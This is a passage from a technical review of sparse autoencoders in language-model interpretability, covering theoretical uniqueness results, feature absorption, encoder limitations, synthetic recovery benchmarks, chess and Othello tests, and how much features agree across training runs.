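A separate theorem covers hierarchies, in which one atom always accompanies another. It shows that, for families of one parent and two children, such as "pet" with "cat" and "dog", a large enough dictionary has features that are active on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child. It does not guarantee that the directions of these features are close to those of the parent and children, and the absorption example below shows why.

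### What the loss favours when nothing is assumed about the data

Dorrell's optimality conditions for the loss with the L1 penalty apply to any set of activations, whether or not atoms exist. The condition that no feature may be active only when another is active comes from a more general rule about directions and values.

For two features, the rule uses the cosine similarity of their directions, s, and feature 2's values, shifted to average zero and then rescaled so that "off" becomes −1. For example, if feature 2 is 1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 otherwise, its average is 0.1. Subtracting the average gives −0.1 for "off" and 0.9 for "on", and rescaling turns these into −1 and 9. At a local optimum, −s must lie between the lowest and highest rescaled values of feature 2 on the inputs where feature 1 is off.

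If the two features are independent, that range runs from −1 to 9 and every possible s satisfies the condition. If feature 1 is "dog" and feature 2 is "labrador", feature 2 is never on while feature 1 is off, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. Then s would have to be 1, which would make the two directions identical.

The problem remains even if the dictionary has no "labrador" feature. Dorrell derives a similar rule for what a dictionary leaves unexplained. Under this rule, an optimal "dog" feature must include some of the labrador direction, even if the network's dog and labrador directions are perpendicular. A researcher who took that feature's direction as the network's representation of dogs would be slightly wrong.

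He also works out the case of a single quantity that varies along one line. An optimal SAE gives it one feature if it is above its minimum less than half the time, and two features pointing in opposite directions if it is above its minimum more often. Researchers have found such pairs in SAEs trained on Gemma 2, a language model from Google. So two SAE features can correspond to one variable in the network simply because feature values can't be negative.

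As the dictionary grows, finer divisions lower the loss. If two features with different directions are active on one data point, a new feature that points straight at that data point can replace them there at a lower penalty, as the diagonal did for "red triangle". With enough features, some optimal dictionary therefore has one feature per data point. Fewer are enough if several data points lie along the same ray from the decoder's offset, and points very close to the offset need no feature.

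Real SAEs are far from this limit. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes a dictionary of 4,096 features trained on 512 million tokens, or 125,000 tokens per feature. Still, the limit means that, under this loss, a larger dictionary does not necessarily approximate a fixed list of features better. The number of features in the ideal solution depends on how the data points are arranged, and a network with few variables could produce activations along many rays.

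Dorrell then checked whether his rule holds for an SAE trained on eighth-layer activations from GPT-2 small processing web text. He found no violations among the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of its 3,700 sufficiently active features. He also found none on English Wikipedia, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Activations from other layers also produced violations, with more the further the layer was from the eighth.

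Most of the violations were hierarchies that don't exist in the training text. On web text, one feature is active on islands and beaches, and another on stray spaces. In code, the islands feature is active only inside nested indentation, where the spaces feature is always active too. On French text, a feature for French loan words is active very widely, including whenever a certain grammatical feature is active.

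The absence of violations on web text shows that the loss constrains real dictionaries as the theory predicts, at least for pairs of features. The violations elsewhere mean that retraining on code would improve the dictionary for code, even though the network has not changed. The dictionary therefore depends on the researcher's choice of data. This isn't evidence against atoms, because the recovery principle also predicts that a dictionary will contain the atoms that are common in its training data, and web text may rarely activate the atoms that matter for code.

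### Absorption with numbers

Let p be the direction for a parent property, such as "dog", and c the direction for whatever distinguishes labradors from other dogs. Both directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The inputs are p + c for a labrador and p for any other dog.

The calculation is the same as for "red triangle". On the input p + c, the dictionary {p, c} activates two features and has an L1 penalty of 2, while the combined dictionary {p, (p + c)/√2} activates one and has a penalty of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs exactly, so the loss is lower for the combined dictionary, in which the "dog" feature does not activate on labradors.

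But in this example the labrador part always has the same strength as the dog part. Add an input in which it is twice as strong, p + 2c. To reconstruct this input, the combined dictionary would need −1 unit of p, which the SAE cannot produce because feature values are never negative. A different mixture, (p + 2c)/√5, does allow exact reconstruction of all three inputs:

| Input | Penalty with {p, c} | Penalty with {p, (p + c)/√2} | Penalty with {p, (p + 2c)/√5} |
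|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p + c | 2 | 1.41 | 1.62 |
| p + 2c | 3 | no exact reconstruction | 2.24 |

The new mixture still has a lower penalty than {p, c}, but the "dog" feature is no longer off for every labrador. It is active at half strength on p + c and off only on p + 2c.

An identity that Peng and colleagues use explains the pattern. If an input contains an amount u of the parent and v of the child, then for any number t

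u·p + v·c = (u − t·v)·p + v·(c + t·p).

The right-hand side tilts the child's direction towards the parent and lowers the parent's value to compensate. Setting t = 1 gives full absorption, and t = ½ gives the last column of the table. The parent's value can't fall below zero, so t can't exceed the smallest ratio of u to v in the data.

Peng and colleagues assume that this ratio has no lower limit above zero, because a child's strength can exceed its parent's by any factor. Then no positive t gives exact reconstruction, so the dictionary cannot absorb the parent without error. Negative values of t remain possible, which is why their theorem on hierarchies determines when features are active but not their directions. In Dorrell's setting the dataset is finite, so the ratio always has a smallest value and some tilt is always possible. Every tilt that keeps the reconstruction exact lowers the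 L1 penalty.

In this example, the two camps differ on how freely features that occur together can vary in strength. The form of the sparsity pressure also matters. An L1 penalty favors the tilted dictionary on p + c, but a fixed limit of two active features doesn't, because both dictionaries use two features there. If the limit is one active feature, no pair of directions, including {p, c}, can reconstruct all three inputs, so the SAE has to give separate directions to different mixtures. Peng and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on a suitable limit.

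Peng and colleagues also compare only dictionaries that satisfy the lower isometry condition, which ordinary SAE training does not impose. The condition excludes any dictionary containing two directions whose cosine similarity is above 1 − γ², or 0.75 when γ = 0.5. This rules out dictionaries with a direction for every data point, because they contain many pairs closer than that.

### The geometry that each encoder assumes

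Both theories let a feature's values be any function of the input, as if a perfect solver chose them. But an SAE has to compute them with its encoder, usually a single matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinear step. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ask which sets of activations such an encoder can pick out, and therefore how a concept's activations must be arranged for one feature to match it.

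With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a threshold, so its active region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. One feature can therefore match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. If three concepts lie along the same direction at strengths 1, 2 and 3, one feature can isolate the strongest and another, pointing the opposite way, can isolate the weakest, but no single feature can isolate the middle one.

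TopK keeps only the k largest feature values for each input, so the region in which a feature is active depends on the rest of the dictionary. In two dimensions with one active feature allowed, each feature is active in a wedge around its direction. TopK can therefore separate concepts by angle in ways that one flat boundary cannot. It has trouble separating them by strength because, if the encoder has no offsets, doubling the input activation doubles every feature's value and the same features stay active. TopK also gives each input the same number of features, although a property that varies along a line needs one and a circular property, as the day of the week may be, needs at least two.

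| Encoder | Requires concepts to be separable by | Can use different numbers of features for different concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | a flat boundary | yes |
| JumpReLU | a flat boundary | yes |
| TopK | angle | no |

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data and real activations, and report that SAEs systematically miss concepts whose arrangement doesn't fit the encoder. They conclude that architectures aren't interchangeable, and designed another, SpaDE, to handle both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimension. Like any encoder, SpaDE makes its own assumptions. The approach works best when the researcher already knows how the model arranges its concepts, which is usually what the SAE was supposed to reveal.

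The encoder's limits weaken the uniqueness theorems, because the recovery principle assumes near-optimal training and the best dictionary may need feature values that a one-step encoder cannot compute. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* cites earlier work in which simple encoders failed to learn good sparse codes even when the dictionary was known and the correct answers were available for training. A limited encoder can still be a reasonable filter, which is why Bricken and colleagues chose one.

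### Changing the problem to gain uniqueness

If ordinary SAEs don't satisfy the conditions for uniqueness, researchers can change the SAE, look for a different object, or change the language model.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* makes three changes to the SAE. It allows negative feature values, so one feature can cover both ends of a direction. It adds a penalty that pushes features that are active together towards right angles, as the theorem requires. In one version, it also replaces the single-step encoder with a five-step one. With all three changes, the SAE was almost perfectly stable on the simpler of two kinds of synthetic data.

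The results were different on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The researchers matched features between SAEs trained from different seeds and measured the overlap between their sets of active features, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). A standard TopK SAE scored 0.40. Allowing negative values raised the score to 0.63, but adding the penalty lowered it to 0.53 and the five-step encoder lowered it to 0.38. That last version had the smallest reconstruction error, which should help according to the theorem. The paper attributes its low score to the difficulty of training it. Alternatively, a real model's activations may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions about variety, which the synthetic data satisfied by construction.

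Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, object to the SAE loss because it concerns one layer in isolation. They instead treat a token's activation as a system that changes over time, with each layer as a time step and information from other tokens as an outside input.

A layer transforms the activation nonlinearly. But for a suitable list of measurements of the activation, the change can still be linear:

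measurements after the layer = A·(measurements before it) + B·(outside input)

This holds exactly if the list is closed, meaning that applying the layer to any combination of the listed measurements gives another combination of them. The eigenvalues of the matrix A, which are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions, then stay the same if someone replaces the measurements with different combinations of them, although the entries of A change. Dhor and Chen prove that researchers can estimate the eigenvalues from M samples with an error proportional to 1/√M, and that only their order remains undetermined. They call this spectral identifiability.

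The estimates converged on all three language models tested, and at the predicted rate on the largest, Qwen3-8B-Base. But if the list of measurements isn't closed, A is only the best linear fit, and its eigenvalues depend on which measurements the researcher chose.

A set of eigenvalues can serve as a fingerprint of a network, but it doesn't contain concepts such as "legal language". Dhor and Chen write that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object." In a well-studied task, working out who receives something in a sentence, the directions associated with the eigenvalues predicted the effects of ablations better than random directions but worse than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Dhor and Chen also propose applying the idea to SAEs by penalizing dictionaries that are not closed under the layer's computation. The penalty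 reduced the disagreement between eigenvalues estimated from two halves of the data by 41% at the same sparsity, though another of their SAE comparisons reversed when they selected features by variance.

The remaining option is to change the language model. According to Barez and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep an SAE fixed and fine-tune the model so that its activations become sparse combinations of the SAE's directions while its task performance stays largely the same. Miller and colleagues (2026) train the model and the SAE together and push the SAE's directions towards right angles with each other. Barez and colleagues say that each activation then has a unique description in terms of features, and that researchers can recover those features reliably.

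To prove uniqueness, Peng and colleagues have to assume that activations are sparse sums of well-separated directions. Fine-tuning trains the model to make this approximately true. This reduces the model's capacity, because it can keep more features than it has dimensions only if their directions still overlap somewhat. The resulting features describe the fine-tuned model, which may be useful to someone who wants to deploy a model that people can monitor. They don't show which variables the original model used, because a researcher who started from a different fixed SAE would have trained the model to use different directions.

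## Recovery tests where the right features are known

Researchers can test an SAE against known features by making the data themselves. They choose a list of directions, add a few of them together to make each artificial activation, train an SAE on the results and compare its dictionary with the original list. SAEs are designed to decompose activations into sparse sums of fixed directions, and these data have that form, so a failure can't be explained by networks storing information in some other way. Success is weaker evidence, because real activations may not be sparse sums.

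### Random directions in a small space

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct number of features, 3,200, and the correct L0, 20. Nobody knows either number for a language model. Earlier synthetic studies, such as Conjecture's in 2022, typically used only about twice as many directions as dimensions.

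In one version of the data, every direction was equally common. In the other, frequencies varied as widely as they seem to in practice, from about 6% of samples for the most common direction to about three in a million for the rarest.

| Architecture | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, realistic frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

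With equal frequencies, BatchTopK found a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 directions, but it explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would consider reasonably good. With realistic frequencies, all four architectures explained about 71%.

TopK's near-perfect score shows that the equal-frequency data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other three architectures failed for some other reason. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features in every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is a little surprising, because the true number of active directions varied from sample to sample, typically between about 15 and 25, and BatchTopK can adjust to that variation while TopK can't.

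Rare directions disappear because the training loss is an average over samples. If a direction is active on only one sample in 100,000, reconstructing that sample badly adds almost nothing to the average. In the realistic version, the rarer half of the directions accounts for only about 0.7% of all activity. An SAE can leave out that half with almost no increase in loss and use the spare features to reduce its error on common directions.

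This explains most of what TopK missed, since the most common 43% of directions account for nearly 99% of the activity, but not what the other three architectures missed. The most common 9% of directions account for only about 59% of the activity, so these SAEs missed many directions that made a real difference to the loss.

The results fit the prediction from Peng and colleagues' recovery principle that common atoms are recovered first. But the principle also implies that a dictionary with as many features as atoms should contain every atom. That did not happen here, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail. The theorem requires training to come close to the best possible result, and an explained variance of 71% suggests that it did not.

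### The wrong number of active features

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when a researcher sets L0 incorrectly. Their smallest dataset has five perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40% of samples, so an average of two are active per sample, which makes the true L0 2. The first direction tends to be active with each of the others.

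A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the features for the other four directions each picked up some of the first direction. When the researchers reversed the correlation, so that the first direction tended to be absent when the others were present, those features picked up a negative amount of it.

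A simplified calculation shows why an SAE's direction for one feature, b, can include part of another, a. Suppose the SAE has a feature for b but cannot also activate one for a. Direction a is active at strength 1 on 40% of all inputs, and on 60% of the inputs that contain b. The decoder's offset can supply the overall average, 0.4. On inputs that contain b, this leaves an error along a of 0.6 in 60% of cases and −0.4 in the rest, for a mean squared error of 0.28. Adding 0.2·a to b's direction reduces it to 0.24. If a were active on only 20% of the inputs with b, the best addition would be −0.2·a. Some addition reduces the error unless a is equally common with and without b.

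Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Negative mixing, as in their example of a French poetry feature that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter", could be widespread in language models because most topics exclude most others.

Another test used 50 directions in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. An SAE with the correct L0 recovered every direction. With an L0 of 18, the SAE learned many features correctly but mixed others together, and with an L0 of 5, the mixing affected every feature. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, so they would have rejected the correct dictionary.

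Correcting L0 later in training does not always help. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and moved to 11 still learned the right directions, but one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the right L0 in a language model by measuring how much the decoder's directions overlap on average. Mixed features share components, so they overlap more. In the 50-direction data, the overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, two small language models, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 of about 200 were also best at detecting known properties of texts. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so if 200 is roughly right, their features may be mixtures.

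The estimate of 200 is rough. For one Gemma layer, the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of L0, and the researchers recommend their measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. In another layer, some features seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. A single L0 may therefore be too high for some features and too low for others. The measure also can't show that a language model has a true L0, because the overlap would have a minimum for almost any activations.

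### A larger and more realistic benchmark

Both studies leave out structure that language probably has. Korznikov and colleagues made their directions independent of one another, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used at most 50 directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard dataset with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 directions are active at once, and the directions' frequencies fall steeply from common to rare.

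Of the 16,384 directions, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. Each tree has one root followed by three generations, with four children per parent. A child can be active only when its parent is, and only one sibling can be active at a time, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. Weaker correlations link directions across the whole list.

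The recommended SAE has 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number, on the assumption that SAEs for language models are also always too small. It therefore cannot recover every true feature, so the benchmark measures how well the SAE's features match individual directions and how reliably they activate when those directions are active.

The second measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the direction is present when the feature is active) with recall (how often the feature is active when the direction is present). The best architecture, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Raising L0 improved recall but reduced precision. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used the correct labels to train a linear classifier, or probe, for each of the 4,096 most common directions. These probes averaged 0.974, so the information was easy to read, but the SAEs did not fully find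 it.

Stronger correlations raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1. This agrees with the calculation above, in which mixing correlated directions reduces the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the weakness to SAE designs and training, because their data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on the same benchmark. The table gives their recovery scores, which are average cosine similarities between true directions and the closest learned features:

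| Architecture | Recovery at L0 20 | Recovery at L0 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Every architecture did better with an L0 well above the true value of 34 than with one below it, which supports the finding that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high.

The ranking is harder to explain. Matryoshka came last here, but it had the best recovery of five architectures in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own experiments, which did not include TopK. The two groups scored recovery differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted Matryoshka's training to reduce the number of features that almost never activate. Easily overlooked training details may therefore matter as much as the architecture.

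### Almost perfect reconstruction without recovery

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, September 2026) separates reconstruction from recovery even more sharply. The study used 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, with up to about eight active at a time. In some pairs, one direction never occurred without the other. Plascencia varied the share of such pairs, the L1 penalty and the dictionary size across a grid of 165 combinations. An SAE passed only if every direction had its own feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

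None of the SAEs passed. Plascencia trained 200 of them under a protocol fixed in advance, covering ten of the combinations. Another 3,300, covering all the combinations, were trained with a faster and more common optimiser. A third of the 3,300 had only 128 features and could not have passed. But partial success was rare too. In the best combination, an average of 4.6% of the directions had a matching feature. Reconstruction was nearly perfect under the main protocol, and doubling the training at one setting made almost no difference.

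Theory had suggested that SAEs would fail differently, because the best possible dictionary for two nested directions merges the child with its parent, as in the absorption example with labradors. None of the 3,500 SAEs contained a merged feature by Plascencia's definition, so results about ideal dictionaries, including Dorrell's, may be a poor guide to what training finds.

These SAEs were unusual, however. Under the main protocol, they had between about 75 and 123 active features per sample, for activations of only 64 numbers. With that many active features, good reconstruction is almost automatic, as Gao and colleagues pointed out. The penalties were also weak. The largest would have reduced the value of a feature active on its own by only 0.01, when true strengths lay between 1 and 2. Even a weak penalty should in principle favour the description with the smallest total activation among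 those that fit perfectly, but training did not reach it. Plascencia tested only the original ReLU design with an L1 penalty. His results are good evidence that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee recovery, but they provide little evidence about SAEs tuned to a sensible L0.

### What a weak encoder loses

An SAE could have the right dictionary and still output the wrong features, because its encoder computes which directions are active in a single step. The first section's three directions, spaced 120 degrees apart, show the problem. A ReLU encoder reads the activation correctly when one feature is active. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, readouts along the three directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU removes the last, so the encoder identifies the right pair but gives each feature half its true strength.

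Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this case, but the encoder would then give 2 instead of 1 when a feature is active alone. No choice of weights and offsets gets every case right. A slower method that searches for the best combination of directions on each input would get them all right, because only one pair of these directions can produce the activation with positive values.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together, a one-step encoder cannot recover every sparse combination, even when a better method could. The difference between the encoder's recovery and the better method's is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap disappears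 only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to find the best sparse description of each activation.

O'Neill and colleagues compared a one-step encoder with a multi-layer encoder and with two methods that solve an optimisation problem for every input. Their main synthetic data had 16 directions in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They separated finding the dictionary from working out which features are active, and report that the more powerful methods were substantially better at the second task for little extra computation. On GPT-2, more flexible encoders also produced features that were easier to interpret.

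The gap probably accounts for only part of the failures described above. Each supervised probe in SynthSAEBench computed a weighted sum and applied a threshold, which is also how a JumpReLU encoder decides whether a feature is active. A one-step encoder could therefore have detected the common directions almost perfectly. It did not because training for sparse reconstruction produced different weights from training with the correct labels.

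A more powerful encoder can make recovery worse. Matching pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. On SynthSAEBench, they had the best reconstruction of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested but matched the true directions poorly. When the researchers packed the same directions into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the data better but recovered the directions less well. The researchers attribute this to accidental overlaps between directions, which can let a flexible encoder fit an activation with unrelated features.

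Some of the error on Korznikov and colleagues' data may be impossible for any encoder to avoid. In the usual theory, identifying which K of N known directions are active requires roughly K·log(N/K) dimensions. With natural logarithms and no further constant, that is about 101 dimensions for their data, which have 100.

### How far synthetic data resemble a language model

Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, because three of the four architectures already fail on independent directions. That doesn't follow, because their directions are unrealistically crowded, which also makes recovery harder. In SynthSAEBench, the cosine similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap about as much. Their formula implies that Korznikov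 and colleagues' 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap about two and a half times as much as the directions in SynthSAEBench.

SynthSAEBench ties a child feature's strength to its parent's, which keeps the ratio between them fairly stable and makes absorption easy. Peng and colleagues assume instead that the ratio varies without limit. Nobody has measured which assumption describes language models better, so the benchmark partly assumes an answer to a disputed question. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know the right number of features, amount of correlation or depth of hierarchy, and that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to include.

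As evidence that the benchmark is realistic, they show that it reproduces several results from language models. For instance, supervised probes beat SAEs in both settings, and Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of feature quality despite poor reconstruction. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) relies on the dataset to check other ways of scoring SAEs. But quite different data could also reproduce the language-model results. TopK's advantage appeared on both groups' synthetic data but not on real activations, where Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with some parts fixed at random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones.

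All these datasets are also built from atoms. They can show how SAEs fail when atoms exist, but they cannot represent the case in the giraffe argument, where the network computes with a few dozen variables that are all active together.

### Chess, Othello and the indirect-object task

Some real networks perform tasks so well defined that researchers can list variables the network should need. The two best-known tests of whether SAEs recover such variables are from 2024 and predate BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

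In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The training data contained only lists of moves, not board positions. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the position of the pieces from both models' activations, so both models contain something like a board.

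The researchers listed properties such as "there is a white knight on f3", 768 for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello. For chess they added strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. They then trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

Coverage takes the feature that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores, so a perfect score requires a separate, accurate feature for every property. Board reconstruction tests whether someone could work out the whole position from the active features. It uses any feature that is right about a property at least 95% of the time when active, even if it misses most cases.

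A high reconstruction score doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own variables. Suppose an SAE learns a feature for a common arrangement of four pieces. Whenever the feature is active, all four pieces are on their squares, so it helps to reconstruct the board. But it detects any one piece poorly, because that piece can stand on the same square in many other arrangements. Like "giraffe", the feature represents a common combination. Its poor detection of single pieces lowers only the coverage score.

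Karvonen and colleagues found features that detected particular properties of the board with over 95% precision. One was active when the player to move had a knight on f3, and another when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. Neither fact is contained in a single token in the list of moves, so these features reflect more than surface patterns in the text. Many other features reflected surface patterns, such as the presence of a particular token.

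The researchers point out that both scores depend on their own preconceptions. A model might represent discs as belonging to "the player to move" or "the opponent" instead of as black or white. An SAE that found those variables would score badly against a list of black and white discs, even though it described the model correctly.

Board positions are also a difficult case for a method that assumes sparsity. At the start of a chess game, 32 of the 768 piece properties are true. Near the end of an Othello game, almost every square is full, so about half of the 128 properties are true. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found similar density inside an Othello model with activations of 128 numbers, where some later layers had nearly 128 dictionary features active on average. The paper treats Othello as a decent simple substitute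 for language, but names this density as a key difference, because dictionary features are far sparser in language models. It also notes that its training was probably not optimal. A poor score on Othello could therefore reflect the game's lack of sparsity, and an SAE might do better on ordinary text.

The other test uses GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model, on one narrow task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Earlier research had worked out much of how the model does this, including that it uses the two names and their order. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used these variables to build a dictionary with the correct labels. The simplest way is to average the activations over all sentences that share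 a value of one variable, such as "the indirect object is Mary".

This supervised dictionary reconstructed the relevant activations well, and editing one variable in it changed the model's answer as intended. The SAEs also contained interpretable features for the task, but editing those features controlled the model less successfully. Because the supervised dictionary succeeded, a lack of suitable directions in the activations could not explain the SAEs' weaker results.

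Makelov and colleagues found that when two variables affected the same activations and one had a slightly larger effect, the SAE's features tended to represent that one and miss the other, even when the model used both. The SAEs also split binary variables into many narrower features that were harder to interpret.

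## Retraining with different random seeds and different data

Nobody has a list of the correct features for an ordinary language model, but researchers can train a second SAE and check whether it learns the same features as the first. If they change only the random seed, the model and data stay the same, so any difference between the two sets of features comes from how the SAEs were initialized.

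### How researchers compare two dictionaries

SAE features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers have to pair them up, usually by the cosine similarity of their directions. The simplest method, best-match comparison, finds the most similar feature in the second dictionary for each feature in the first. One-to-one matching, also called Hungarian matching after the algorithm it uses, allows each feature only one partner and chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity.

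The two methods can disagree when one dictionary has split a feature. Suppose run 1 has two comma features, while run 2 has one comma feature and a feature for dates:

| Cosine similarity | Run 2: comma | Run 2: date |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1: comma in a list | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Run 1: comma before a clause | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, best-match comparison finds a counterpart for both comma features. One-to-one matching has to pair one of them with the date feature. It chooses the pairs with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 because their total of 1.1 is higher than the alternative's 0.9. The second comma feature then counts as missing, since 0.2 is below the cut-off.

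The choice between one-to-one matching and best-match comparison rarely matters in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both on the same dictionaries, and the resulting sets of matched features overlapped by about 98%. Best-match comparison also takes much less time and memory. According to a blog post by EleutherAI, a research group, one-to-one matching of two dictionaries with 131,000 features took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

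Whether the comparison includes the encoder matters more, because two features can have the same decoder direction and still respond to different inputs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026; first circulated in 2025) matched encoder directions and decoder directions separately. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities reached 0.7. According to the EleutherAI post, an early report of the same project, this cut-off excludes over 99% of the features for which the two matchings disagree. The similarities also fall into a high group and a low group, so the cut-off isn't entirely arbitrary.

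### Two runs, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. The earlier post gives 53% for SAEs of the same size on the same layer, so the exact figure is less certain than the general result. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30%.

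These figures are far above chance, so training does find something that recurs. But the overlap is much lower than it should be if training simply uncovered a fixed list of features. Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly, and with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. The curve that best fitted this share levelled off above zero.

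The overlap also depends on the researcher's settings:

| Change | Overlap between seeds |
|---|---|
| Larger dictionary | falls |
| More active features per token, in TopK SAEs | falls |
| Longer training | rises |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK | rises |

The last difference remained when Paulo and Belrose controlled for L0. It helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries, found that more than 90% of features were shared. The low figure for Llama is harder to interpret because its SAEs had more features than those for the smaller models, so the figure could reflect the larger model, the larger dictionary, or both.

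The EleutherAI post suggested that feature absorption might explain the differences between runs, since each run might absorb different cases into its specific features. In the published paper, Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption is not the main cause. Absorption gets worse when fewer features are active and when training lasts longer, but both changes increased the overlap between runs. They instead attribute the differences to the loss having many local minima, so training from different starting points can settle on different solutions. They add that one might have expected those solutions to have more in common.

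Paulo and Belrose tested how well automated labels predicted which passages activate each feature. The average accuracy was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. Features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant share of those found in only one run also scored well. This suggests that many unshared features are meaningful, so researchers can't discard them all.

For example, one run had a feature for definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text, with a score of 0.91. Its partner in the other run was a poorly described feature for punctuation and short connecting words, and the similarity between the two was 0.27. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical. But a researcher with only the second dictionary might conclude that the model has no such feature for legal language.

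### How often each feature comes back

If a feature appears in only one of two runs, we can't tell whether it would appear in about half of all runs or in almost all of them. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and an L0 of 64. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

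Gerasimov and colleagues found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. This average can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42% because it is also the expected share of features that would reappear in a single new run. However, the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In this experiment, 52% were stable and 10% were unstable. The other 38% met neither definition, although the researchers emphasise the stable and unstable groups and describe relatively few features as lying in the middle. To produce the overall average of 0.75, these middle features must have reappeared in a little over 60% of runs on average, so whether a researcher finds one of them is partly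 luck.

Stable and unstable features also had different kinds of labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "wr" or "Tro", and a typical stable one to the phrase "no longer" or to reflexive pronouns. Given only the labels, GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy.

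To measure how much stable and unstable features contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues set features to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result to the later layers of GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%). Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next token.

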